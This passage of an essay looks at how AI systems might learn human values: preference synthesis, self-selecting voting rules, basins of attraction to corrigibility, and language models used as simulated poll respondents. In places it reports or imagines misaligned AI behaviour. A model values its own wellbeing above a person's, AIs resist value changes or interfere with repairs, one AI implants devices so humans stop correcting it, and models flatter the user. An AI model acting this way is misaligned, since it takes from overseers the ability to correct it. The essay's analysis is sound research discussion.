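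1. Find the basic preferences. People carry mental models of their situation. A basic preference is any judgement inside such a model, for example that one outcome is better than another or that an action was a mistake. The AI looks for meta-preferences in the same way.
2. Keep only the judgements that belong to reasonable situations. A woman may walk past a restaurant and think that she would like some sushi. A man who took another street may be someone who would have thought the same. Both judgements count. Armstrong discards judgements from stranger situations because people will endorse almost anything in some situation or other, if necessary after brain surgery.
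3. Combine what is left. The AI weights most preferences by their strength and adds them up. For preferences about what kind of person to be, it uses a "smooth minimum", which depends mostly on whichever preference is doing worst.
4. Let the meta-preferences change the result. A weak one might lower the weight of a desire that the person disowns, while a strong one might replace the method of combination itself.

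Adding scores and taking their minimum can favour different futures. Suppose one future scores 10 for long life and 0 for freedom, and another scores 4 for each. Adding favours the first by 10 to 8, while a strict minimum favours the second by 4 to 0. Armstrong thinks people usually judge futures more by the minimum. Most of them would hate a totalitarian takeover even if longer lives made up for it in the total score.

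The second step also lets the designers avoid much of the trouble with idealisation. Nobody has ever thought for a thousand years, so the values someone would reach by doing so count only if she already wishes, in ordinary life, that her own values were more like them.

Armstrong admits that parts of the method are arbitrary, including how strong a meta-preference must be before it seriously changes the method. Suppose Lena's appetite for cheap meat has a strength of 6 and her dislike of animal suffering has a strength of 4. She also has a meta-preference, which is that she wishes she cared less about food. If that wish halves her appetite, her dislike of animal suffering outweighs it by 4 to 3, but if the wish reduces her appetite by only a quarter, the appetite is still stronger, by 4.5 to 4. Lena may have an opinion about how much such wishes should count, but the AI would then have to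 decide how much that opinion should count.

He compares his starting rules to the first sketch of a racing car. He supplies four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and the AI completes the design and may overrule him. He is looking for an adequate result and doesn't believe a best one exists, so he accepts that different starting rules may lead to different results. He also expects the future to be rich enough that most compromises will require giving up little. But the person may never approve of the result. People are often contrary, and Lena might object to any utility function the AI showed her just because the AI said it was hers.

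### People who don't want to hear the other side

Wei Dai, who thinks AI safety depends partly on unsolved problems in philosophy, objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. His post on a related question, *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, gives the examples of people with no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, communities that award status for moral certainty, and powerful people who prefer advisers who agree with them. Dai would worry less if the AI used Armstrong's method on someone like MacAskill. But even thoughtful people have different meta-preferences, which would probably lead them to different values, and if there is one true morality, those values can't all be right.

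Armstrong answered that he would give such people's ordinary preferences more weight than their meta-preferences. He finds the idea of one true morality less coherent the more he works on the subject, though he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular moral theory. Without such a theory, he doesn't count it as a failure if two people end up with different values.

The first answer makes the agenda less attractive, because somebody must decide whose meta-preferences are poor. A believer may avoid atheist books to protect his faith, and a recovering gambler may avoid casinos to protect his savings. Both are avoiding something that might change what they want. Designers who overrule the believer but respect the gambler need a reason that they can't find in either man's meta-preferences.

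Dai also pointed out that some good meta-preferences are hard to follow. If MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, an AI that respects this wish has to be good at philosophy. Armstrong replied that the AI could in principle simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied. Armstrong expected his own method to produce something cruder, and thought MacAskill would understand its purpose but be bothered by its patches. Dai hopes that philosophers will find a method as clearly right as those of mathematics and science. If they don't, he thinks countries will need to cooperate so that competition doesn't lock in anyone's values too early.

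### A vote on the voting rule

Armstrong's method deals with one person at a time. A group has to choose a rule together, and the 100 people voting on the distant planets show why that is difficult. Plurality selected option A for them, instant runoff selected C and pairwise majority selected B. Suppose they now vote on which of these three rules to use, and each person ranks the rules by the options they select:

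| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | Plurality | Pairwise majority | Runoff |
| 35 people | Runoff | Pairwise majority | Plurality |
| 25 people | Pairwise majority | Runoff | Plurality |

Each of the three rules wins when the people polled use it to choose the rule. Under plurality, plurality wins with 40 first choices. Under instant runoff, pairwise majority is eliminated, its 25 votes go to instant runoff, and instant runoff beats plurality by 60 to 40. Under pairwise majority, pairwise majority beats plurality by 60 to 40 and instant runoff by 65 to 35.

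This happens because each rule stands for a different option, so the second ballot is the first one with the names changed. A third vote, on how to hold the second, would have the same ballot. Koray and Slinko give a similar example in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*. It has 19 voters and four rules, including the Borda count, and each rule elects itself.

A rule is self-selective, for a given set of preferences and rival rules, if it picks itself when people use it to choose among the rules. People are indifferent between rules that select the same option, so the rule only has to win under at least one way of breaking these ties.

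Some rules fail even this generous test. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, two people rank five options *a, b, c, d, e*, and a third ranks them *e, b, c, d, a*. The Borda count selects *b*, with 9 points to 8 for *a*. If the three must choose between the Borda count and letting the first person decide, two of them prefer the dictatorship, because she would choose *a* and they prefer *a* to *b*. With two candidates, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, so it selects the dictatorship over itself.

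Semih Koray had already shown that almost every reasonable rule fails somewhere. His theorem, from the 2000 paper *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*, covers cases with at least three options and rules that meet three conditions:

- The rule always selects exactly one option.
- It treats the options alike, whatever their names.
- It selects any option that everyone ranks first.

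Among these rules, only a dictatorship is self-selective for every possible set of preferences and against every finite list of rivals. A dictatorship passes because it selects the dictator's favourite option, so no rival rule can produce an outcome she prefers.

The test is demanding because a rule must select itself even over rivals that no society would consider. Koray and Slinko therefore allow only rivals that never select an option when everyone prefers another. Any rule of this kind that selects itself over a wide enough range of such rivals is either a dictatorship or a rule that gives one particular voter their least preferred option among those the restriction permits. So familiar rules still fail after the most absurd ones are excluded, and someone must decide what to exclude before the vote.

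A more promising escape is to drop the assumption that people judge rules only by their results. Koray and Slinko mention work by Nicolas Houy in which voters may object to dictatorship on principle, even when it would benefit them. Suppose 15 of the 40 people who want the planets left wild think plurality is unfair because it ignores second choices, and now rank pairwise majority first, plurality second and instant runoff third. Their change is enough to make all three rules choose pairwise majority. It wins under plurality because it has 40 first choices, while instant runoff has 35 and plurality has 25. Under instant runoff, plurality drops out, its votes go to pairwise majority, and pairwise majority wins by 65 to 35. It also wins under its own rule.

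A vote on the rules can add information if people have opinions about fairness that they didn't express in the first vote. But the designers must decide whether to tell voters which option each rule would select, because someone who knows that plurality will save her favourite planets may be more likely to believe that plurality is fair.

### A separate rule for amendments

Real societies usually choose their voting rules before they know what they will vote on. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) model people who choose how many votes a proposal needs to replace the status quo, without yet knowing what the proposals will be. A rule is self-stable if no other rule could get enough votes to replace it in a vote held under the existing rule. In an earlier version of the work, Barberà and Jackson found that a society may have no self-stable rule.

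For example, suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo can require one, two or three votes for any change. Ada and Ben want to require one vote, and Cleo wants to require two. All of them would rather require two than three.

- If one vote is enough, Cleo can raise the requirement to two by herself.
- If it takes two votes, Ada and Ben can lower the requirement to one.
- If it takes three, they all agree to lower it to two.

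The group could go on amending its rule for ever.

Barberà and Jackson therefore consider constitutions with two rules, one for ordinary business and another for amendments. They call using the same rule for both "dangerously simplistic", because for many societies no such constitution is self-stable. They prove in the working paper that a self-stable constitution always exists with separate rules, and they argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure.

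Ada, Ben and Cleo can end their cycle by requiring all three to agree to any amendment. If ordinary business initially requires one vote, Ada and Ben will refuse to raise the requirement. If it initially requires two, Cleo will refuse to lower it. Either rule lasts, so whoever writes the first draft decides how many votes ordinary business requires. Yudkowsky feared something similar when he kept special majorities out of CEV's starting procedure. The problem would be worse for an AI project, because its designers would write both the first rule and the rule for changing it.

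### Votes about votes about votes

Each vote on a rule needs a rule of its own, but this is harmless if the votes eventually agree. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) sets out Suzuki and Horita's definition of when they do. Given a list of permitted voting rules and a set of options, one works out which option each rule selects, then which rule each would select for choosing the option, then which rule each would select for making that choice, and so on. People's preferences converge if, at some level, every rule on the list leads to the same result.

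With all three rules on the list, the 100 people's original preferences never converge, because every level repeats the first. If the designers remove one rule, the preferences converge after a single vote. Between two candidates, plurality, runoff and pairwise majority all reduce to a simple majority, so they can't disagree:

- With plurality and runoff on the list, both elect runoff by 60 to 40, and the result is C.
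- With plurality and pairwise majority, both elect pairwise majority by 60 to 40, and the result is B.
- With runoff and pairwise majority, both elect pairwise majority by 65 to 35, and the result is again B.

A designer who wanted every planet settled could have ensured that outcome by leaving pairwise majority off the list. A report that mentioned only the voters' agreement on their own procedure would be true, but it would omit the designer's control over the options.

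*Social Mechanism Design* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) starts from the claim that an infinite regress shouldn't be a problem in practice, because people's preferences about rules have limited complexity and a coherent structure. This is plausible for living voters, since hardly anyone has a view on how to vote on how to vote on a voting rule. Simulated people with centuries to spare might develop one, but that wouldn't help the 100 people. Stopping at the second level wouldn't help them either, because they would still have three rules that would each win a vote held under that same rule.

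Individuals stop such regresses all the time. A woman choosing a flat may wonder whether she has seen enough flats, and then whether she is wondering about this sensibly, but eventually she signs a lease. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* asks what makes it rational to stop. One good reason would be that another round of thought wouldn't change the decision. The 100 people have that reason when they are choosing between only two rules. With three, another round wouldn't change anything either, but only because they would disagree in the same way again.

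### Starting roughly right

Another reply to this circularity is that the rules don't have to be exactly right. An AI that starts with roughly the right values, and keeps correcting them, might end up with the same values as one that started with perfect ones. The set of starting points from which this works is called a basin of attraction, by analogy with a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it is placed.

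Christiano made an early version of this argument about corrigible AIs, which help their overseers correct them. Such an AI may have only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, but it knows she would want it to have a better one. Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, describes the basin as an abstract picture of how engineers test a design, find a fault, repair it and test again. The AI has to be corrigible because most AIs that aren't would have reasons to interfere with the repairs.

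Roger Dearnaley extends the argument to any sufficiently capable AI whose values start close enough to ours. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* gives three conditions. The AI must be willing to change its values, it must care about what people want when it changes them, and its changes must be improvements on balance and never take it out of the basin.

It is hard to make an AI willing to change its values. If it judges replacement values by its present ones, it will reject them, because the two sets would sometimes lead to different choices. If it judges the new values by themselves, it will accept them. Neither result shows which values are better, just as the 100 people learned nothing when the vote under each voting rule chose that same rule.

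Dearnaley proposes judging both sets of values by a third standard, what the AI's creators would want it to value if they were more capable. The AI can't compute this standard, but it can collect evidence about which set of values comes closer to it. That evidence includes the enormous record people have left of what they want and the new decisions they make every day, some of which they later regret. He notes that humans already do something like this when they decide, against their current values, that those values should change.

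The AI must also care about meeting the standard. Dearnaley argues that a made object gets its purpose from its maker, so an AI that wants things for itself has a construction flaw. But an AI could accept this argument and reply that it is happy to be flawed. Dearnaley concedes that an AI with as much self-interest as a human probably would. He thinks that an AI with only a little self-interest would agree to lose it. At some level between these two, the argument exactly offsets the self-interest, and that level lies on the edge of the basin. He is confident that the basin has some real width, but he hasn't measured it.

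He tried parts of the argument on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It reproduced most of his account of purpose but missed the point that anyone who holds a set of values will always vote for those values. He guessed that GPT-4 was near the basin but possibly not inside it. The test is weak evidence either way, because a model can explain why it ought to give something up without being disposed to do so.

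### What evidence cannot correct

The same argument has a precise form in probability theory. Suppose an AI is unsure whether people would, on reflection, give farm animals a great deal of weight. It sees a series of people visit slaughterhouses and then stop eating meat. Say that each such observation is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and that the observations are independent. If the AI starts with probability *p*, then after *n* observations

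odds in favour = *p*/(1 − *p*) × 3ⁿ

Converting the odds back into probabilities gives:

| Starting probability | After 3 observations | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 96% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 21% | 71% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows support Dearnaley. One designer gave the hypothesis ten times the probability the other did, but after ten observations the difference hardly matters. The designers could disagree substantially about the starting values and still build AIs that reach the same conclusion.

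The last row is the exception, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Few designers would enter a zero on purpose, but they can do it by leaving a hypothesis out. If every hypothesis the AI considers is about what humans want, no amount of evidence will lead it to the hypothesis that cows should have a vote of their own.

Putting that hypothesis on the list doesn't help unless some evidence bears on it. What visitors do at slaughterhouses is evidence about people, but it is equally likely whether or not cows should have a vote, unless someone has already decided that human opinion is evidence about who deserves one. Without that assumption, each observation multiplies the odds by 1, so a starting probability of 1 per cent stays at 1 per cent. Which humans the AI should serve and how it should combine their preferences are similar questions, and Dearnaley leaves both to later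 research. He thinks the right group could be anything from about 50 people to all eight billion. But his AI is guided by what "its creators" would want, and it can't collect evidence about that until it knows who counts as a creator.

The AI must also interpret the evidence correctly. Suppose a man watches videos until three in the morning. One AI treats each such night as three-to-one evidence that he values the videos. Another treats it as three-to-one evidence that he has a habit he would like to lose. If both start at 50 per cent, then after ten nights the first is 99.998 per cent sure that he values the videos and the second is equally sure that he doesn't. More evidence can therefore increase their disagreement, so "roughly right" has to cover both the AI's first guess about the values and its theory of how behaviour reveals them.

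In the table, an AI that initially gives the hypothesis a 1 per cent probability still thinks it is probably false after three observations. If the AI then does something irreversible, such as designing a food system that nobody can later change, the next seven observations come too late. An AI can also spoil its own evidence. A commenter on Dai's post imagines one that implants a device in every human to make them praise paperclips, and then finds that nobody wants to correct it. Most people would have objected to the device beforehand, so this AI probably started outside the basin.

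The same commenter worries more about a slow version in which nobody does anything obviously wrong. An AI helps to build a society, the society shapes its children, and the children correct the AI. The commenter would be astonished if this process had only one possible stable result after several generations. Some results might appal us, though the people living in them would see no problem. The commenter suggests favouring the result that leaves humans able to survive as hunter-gatherers. This would steer the AI away from a world where people sit smiling with electrodes in their brains, but someone would have to put that value in by hand.

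Dai concluded more broadly that an overseer and her corrigible AI form a single system, so if her values are distorted, the system's are too. Her ability to correct the AI helps only if her own values tend to correct themselves. Someone replying to Dai guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. On this view, people are more likely to be wrong about a particular moral question than about how to learn and reason in general, and good habits of reasoning will eventually expose particular mistakes. Dai asked whether humanity would be careful enough for this to work. He estimated that at most three people were then working full time on how values and philosophical methods ought to correct themselves.

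### Which regresses close

The simulated people can settle some of the rules. The easiest to settle depend on facts about the respondents, such as whether someone understands a question better with a diagram. An AI that starts with a poor guess about such a fact can test it and improve, provided it hasn't ruled out the right answer. A group can also settle its voting rule if enough of its members share a view of fairness, as the 15 objectors to plurality showed.

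Other regresses can end at more than one answer. Plurality, runoff and pairwise majority each win when the vote on which rule to use is held under that rule, and if changing the rule requires unanimity, Ada's group keeps whichever of two rules it starts with. Meta-preferences can work in the same way. Whether someone refuses to hear criticism of his values or seeks it out, he will endorse his own approach. The question of who votes probably has several stable answers too, since an electorate might vote to stay as it is whether or not it includes proxies for the unborn. Designers can't justify any of these starting points by showing that it leads to its own endorsement, because its rivals do too. They also can't treat a rule's failure to elect itself as a serious mark against it, since dictatorship always passes that test and the Borda count sometimes fails it.

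Without a separate amendment rule, the regress in Ada's group never ends. Someone outside the group has to decide when to stop, and that decision also determines which rule the group ends up with.

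## What experiments with simulated respondents show

Researchers have built small versions of the poll with language models as the respondents. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) went furthest in *Utility Engineering*, training a language model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The simulation was modelled on real assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lot discuss a public question and try to agree on an answer.

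Mazeika and colleagues began by asking existing models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and used their choices to infer how highly each model ranked every outcome. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, and that GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. The researchers wanted to replace values like these with more defensible ones.

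### The simulated assembly

The assembly worked as follows:

1. The researchers made 15,932 questions from a list of 373 outcomes. Each question asked which of two outcomes was more valuable.
2. For each question, they drew ten citizens from US census data, which supplied age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They added a political party using figures for each state.
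3. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B played all ten citizens. They could see one another's profiles, except for party, income and marital status.
4. The discussion lasted two turns. In each turn, the program picked a citizen at random to comment in one to three sentences, and added the comment to everyone's record of the discussion.
5. Each citizen then voted, and the share of votes for an outcome became the assembly's answer.

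If the program followed this description literally, at least eight of the ten citizens voted without having spoken.

Mazeika and colleagues then retrained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 12,745 of the questions. If a share *p* of the citizens chose option A, the training minimised

−*p* log *P*(A) − (1 − *p*) log *P*(B)

where *P*(A) is the probability that the model answers A. This quantity is lowest when *P*(A) equals *p*, so if seven of the ten citizens choose A, the model learns to choose A 70 per cent of the time. A second term discouraged changes in how the model handled ordinary text.

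On the remaining 3,187 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 41.7 per cent of the time before retraining and 79.6 per cent afterwards. Random guessing would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time. Each outcome appeared in about 85 questions on average, so the training questions probably included both outcomes from most test questions, paired with other outcomes. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the model learned how the assembly ranked those 373 outcomes, but weaker evidence that it learned values it would apply to new ones.

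To measure political bias, the researchers had models rank 150 US policies and compared the rankings with those of simulated politicians. They plotted the results on a map whose main axis runs from the political left to the political right. Existing models cluster together, which the researchers link to earlier reports that language models lean left. They describe the retrained model's bias as "visibly reduced", but they show the change only as a point on the map, without a number. Llama 3.3 70B simulated both the politicians and the citizens. If it misrepresents conservatives in the same way in both roles, the mistake won't show up on the map.

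### Why follow this assembly?

Mazeika and colleagues chose an assembly as their target because real assemblies reflect a population's diversity and discuss an issue before deciding, which they argue reduces bias and polarisation. That argument is about people who listen to each other, but in this experiment one language model wrote two short comments and cast all ten votes. The accuracy test compared the retrained model with the simulated assembly, not with real Americans.

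Even with a perfect simulation, the results would have depended on the size of the assembly. If 60 per cent of Americans prefer A to B and the program draws ten of them at random, the assembly will favour B about one time in six and tie about one time in five. Retraining on thousands of questions may average out some of these sampling errors, but a larger assembly would have produced fewer of them.

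The choice of electorate is harder to defend. Only simulated Americans voted, although the outcomes included AIs gaining the right to own property, and the researchers also wanted to correct how models compare American lives with foreign ones. In their diagram of the method, a model first values one American life as much as five Norwegian lives, then comes to value American and Norwegian lives equally. Many people would welcome that change, but an American assembly might not vote for it. If the assembly put American lives first, the researchers would have to either reject its decision or give up equality. They had already decided that unequal valuations and political bias were faults before any simulated citizen voted. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and hope for better simulations, but even with a better simulation they would still have to choose between equality and the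 assembly's decision if the two conflicted.

In 2018, researchers built simulated voters using data from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They fitted statistical models to the choices of about 1.3 million visitors, so that the models could vote on new dilemmas. This approach became known as virtual democracy. The models represented only people who had visited the website, and their votes could depend only on the features that the website varied, such as the victims' age and sex. A later project modelled the donors, volunteers, recipients and staff of a food charity, and had the models vote on where to send donations. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes a newer version, in which language models act as "proxy citizens" for individuals or groups in civic processes.

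### Do the answers match what people say now?

Researchers can check whether a simulated person answers as the real one would today, because they can ask both. Three projects do this in different ways. Du, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *ValueSim*, try to predict individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of moral, religious and political attitudes. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, study how people trade off a long life, income and pleasant work. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, test opinions on South Korean policy. Each project made these choices before any simulated person answered:

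| Choice | Du and colleagues | Abdel Haq and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 survey respondents | US adults | South Koreans |
| Model | Four, including GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.4 | Six, including GPT-6-sol |
| Persona | A backstory written from up to 232 of the person's answers | No personal details in the main test | 640 profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region |
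| Question | The person's remaining survey questions | Which of two life stories would you prefer for yourself? | Which of two policies do you favour? |
| Rule | Merge three predictions of one person's answer | Estimate average trade-offs from all the choices | Count the share choosing each policy |

ValueSim makes separate predictions that focus on a person's reasoning, emotions and habits. Even with a backstory based on most of the survey, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, predicted only 50.4 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 19.4 per cent for chance. It did better on moral and religious questions (56.1 per cent) than on technology (28.3 per cent). A poll can still be accurate if many mistakes about individuals cancel out, but they won't cancel out if the model makes the same mistake about everyone.

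Abdel Haq and colleagues wrote 28 short biographies and randomly varied details such as the person's income and age at death. They gave people and GPT-5.4 the same pairs of biographies to choose between, and collected the model's choices before publishing the human results, so the model couldn't have learned those results in training. Two people shown the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The model's choices correlated at 0.33 with people's, so they predicted a person's choice better than another person's did.

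This doesn't mean the model understands people better than they understand each other. People are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for GPT-5.4. The model also tends to choose what the majority chooses. The researchers estimate that it picks the story most people really prefer 86 per cent of the time, with a wide margin of error. When it answered without reasoning first, the values it put on longevity and on avoiding hardship at work, measured in income, were within 50 per cent of people's.

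That result is impressive as an estimate of the average American's preferences, but it is less useful for a poll, which also has to measure disagreement. After allowing for inconsistency, the researchers estimate that on average a fifth of people really prefer the less popular story. A thousand copies of GPT-5.4 would nearly all choose the same story, so a poll of them would miss that minority. Giving the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and even their answers to an attitude questionnaire, brought no meaningful improvement.

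Jang and colleagues found the same loss of variety with much richer profiles. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 4 to 8 per cent of the time, but two GPT-6-sol personas who shared those traits did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time. When the survey showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. So a designer who gave every group its fair share of personas would still get the groups' opinions wrong.

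Models with more information about each person have had mixed success. In an earlier study, researchers interviewed over 1,000 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. It predicted their survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 studies in which models were given each person's answers to over 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation, the average correlation with the real person's answers was only 0.20. The models did only modestly better than a generic one that knew nothing about the person. The earlier study used different measures and questions, so the two results don't contradict each other, but success on a standard survey doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

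### The model's training gets a vote

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, list five obstacles to accurate simulation:

- Models lack diversity. In one game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points, and gets 20 extra for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Language models nearly always asked for 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.
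- They are biased, in the sense that they make systematic mistakes about particular groups.
- They are sycophantic, meaning that they give answers designed to please the user.
- They can produce humanlike answers by alien means. In personality tests, they reproduce broad patterns but go wrong on individual questions.
- They may fail to generalise to questions and populations that researchers haven't yet studied.

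Anthis and colleagues think all five are tractable, and they recommend cautious use in pilot studies, where a false lead does little harm. Their optimism has some support from 70 survey experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4's predictions of the average effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. But predicting how a new wording shifts the average is easier than predicting who holds which view, and a poll used to set an AI's goals must be far more accurate than a pilot study.

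Sycophancy and lack of diversity matter most for the circularity objection, because they can bring a developer's values into the poll. Training a model on human raters' judgements tends to make it agreeable and cautious, and it may stay that way when it plays somebody cruel or stubborn. GPT-4, for example, was more trusting than people are in experiments on trust. Anthis and colleagues also point out that about 90 per cent of the chief executives of the largest US companies are men, but a model trained to be a fair assistant by avoiding stereotypes might inaccurately simulate as many women as men.

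Suppose 30 of 100 people would vote to let factory farming continue after hearing the arguments. If the developer's training makes the model less likely to defend cruelty, only 5 of the simulated people might vote that way. The training would have changed 25 votes even though it is not part of the voting rule. Someone who opposes factory farming might like the result, but it would not reflect what the 100 people think.

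Designers can't correct this just by making every persona less agreeable, because a model can make people too nice on one question and too hostile on another. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reviews evidence of a "harmlessness bias", a shift towards socially desirable answers on sensitive topics. It also describes a study in which GPT-3.5 exaggerated hostility between political parties and racial groups about sevenfold.

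Unlike most of the commitments that go into a poll, this one is partly measurable. Researchers can ask a model a question with no persona, add personal details step by step, and compare each result with real people's answers. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-6-sol. The table gives the percentage choosing the first policy in each pair:

| Question | No persona | "Korean citizen" | Demographics | Full profile | Real people |
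|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for floods and heat, or switch to renewables? | 1 | 19 | 89 | 97 | 70 |
| Develop solar and wind, or recycling? | 100 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 |
| Flexible work for parents, or better-paid leave? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Easier home loans, or reserved housing for families? | 49 | 50 | 97 | 98 | 53 |

On parental leave, the personas made no difference, so the model's own answer decided the vote. On the two climate questions, describing the respondents reversed the majority. The housing result without a persona probably looks accurate only by chance. The researchers changed only the order of the options between prompts, so a model that always picked the option in one position would also produce a result of about 50 per cent. Over all eight questions, demographics reduced the average gap from 41 points to 30, and the full profiles did no better, at 31.

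These figures can't separate the effect of assistant training from the effect of the text the model learned from earlier. Removing part of the alignment training and asking the same questions again could separate them better. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) makes this comparison across several families of models.

### How far the answers move

On the climate questions, different reasonable ways of setting up the poll gave different answers with this model. Cummins (2025) tested the same problem more systematically in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. He simulated 85 people in 252 ways, varying the model, the amount of personal information, whether he asked the questions together or separately, and how much randomness or reasoning he allowed.

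The real people had answered one questionnaire about whether people get what they deserve and another about their gut feelings towards black and white Americans. The correlation between the two was 0.26. The simulations gave correlations from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong link in either direction. The most accurate set-up, using GPT-3.5, gave 0.24. The correlation fell to −0.18 when Cummins raised the model's randomness setting from 1 to 1.5, and to zero when he lowered it to 0.5.

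The human correlation is uncertain too, because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins used half of the real sample to estimate the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, so the simulations, with a typical error of 0.26, weren't much worse than a very small survey. But he found no set-up that was reliably good. Set-ups that ranked people accurately on one questionnaire tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the two questionnaires. He also reran part of a well-known earlier study in 66 ways, and the correlation between the simulated and human patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

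Better personas can remove some of this error. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gives each simulated person lasting attitudes that influence all their answers. In two models, this reduced errors in the links between answers by about a third compared with personas that had only demographics. Adding hobbies and daily routines helped much less, so the improvement didn't come just from a longer description.

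Designers need human answers to compare with to make improvements like this. If they have already asked real people a question, they can choose the set-up that best reproduces the answers, but they hardly need a simulation for that question. For a new question, they must assume that the set-up that worked best on old questions will still work best. That assumption is risky, because in Cummins's results a set-up that closely reproduced the range of answers to one questionnaire was no more likely to do so for the other.

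### What people would say after reflection

CEV and Christiano's proposals depend on what people would say after much more thought. No researcher has such answers to check a simulation against, and the nearest comparison covers a few days.

In 2017, a panel of South Koreans studied and discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors before giving a final opinion, a process called a deliberative poll. Among those who took a side, 57.0 per cent favoured resuming at the start, 59.3 per cent after studying the arguments and 59.2 per cent after three days of deliberation. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated people from records of the real first survey, gave them summaries of the arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. They repeated this with six models.

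Support for resuming started between 29 and 89 per cent, depending on the model, and was between 31 and 49 per cent after the debates. All six models therefore reached the opposite decision from the real panel, even though each correctly named the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked it directly.

Much of the apparent persuasion in the simulated debates had little to do with listening to anyone else. Jang and colleagues' other debates, on Korean policy, looked convincing, with simulated people giving reasons, replying to each other, and changing sides 35 to 50 per cent of the time. But when each simulated person could see only their own earlier comments, the groups reached nearly the same final positions as in the full debates in five of the six models. In the reactor experiment, 81 to 93 per cent of the simulated people changed sides when the researchers presented an opposing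 argument as the simulated person's own previous statement. Fewer changed sides when the same argument came from another participant than when it had no named source. These results are a reason to doubt that discussion in Mazeika and colleagues' assembly had the effect it has in a real one.

The real panel also had expert presentations, moderators and far more time, and each simulated person had only five personal details. A fuller simulation might do better, but even one that predicted the panel perfectly would not show what people would value after years of thought. Two models of Ana could both correctly predict that she eats meat today and would still eat it after a weekend of discussion, yet disagree about whether she would stop after ten years of thought. Her recorded answers would not show which model is right. Researchers could follow people for decades and test predictions of how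 their views change, but much of that change would come from ageing, marriage and the news rather than from thought.

Without such data, a simulation's mistakes can be hard to tell from moral progress. Abdel Haq and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 reason before choosing between life stories. Its choices then matched people's choices slightly better, but relative to income it valued a longer life about 2.3 times as highly as people did, compared with about 1.4 times when it answered at once. The researchers suggest that such trade-offs may depend more on intuition than on deliberation. One could also argue that people underrate a long life until they think about it carefully, and that the reasoning model is closer to what they would conclude. Whether a designer treats the gap as an error or an improvement depends on whether they take people's present answers as the standard or assume that the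 model reasons as people would if they reflected well.
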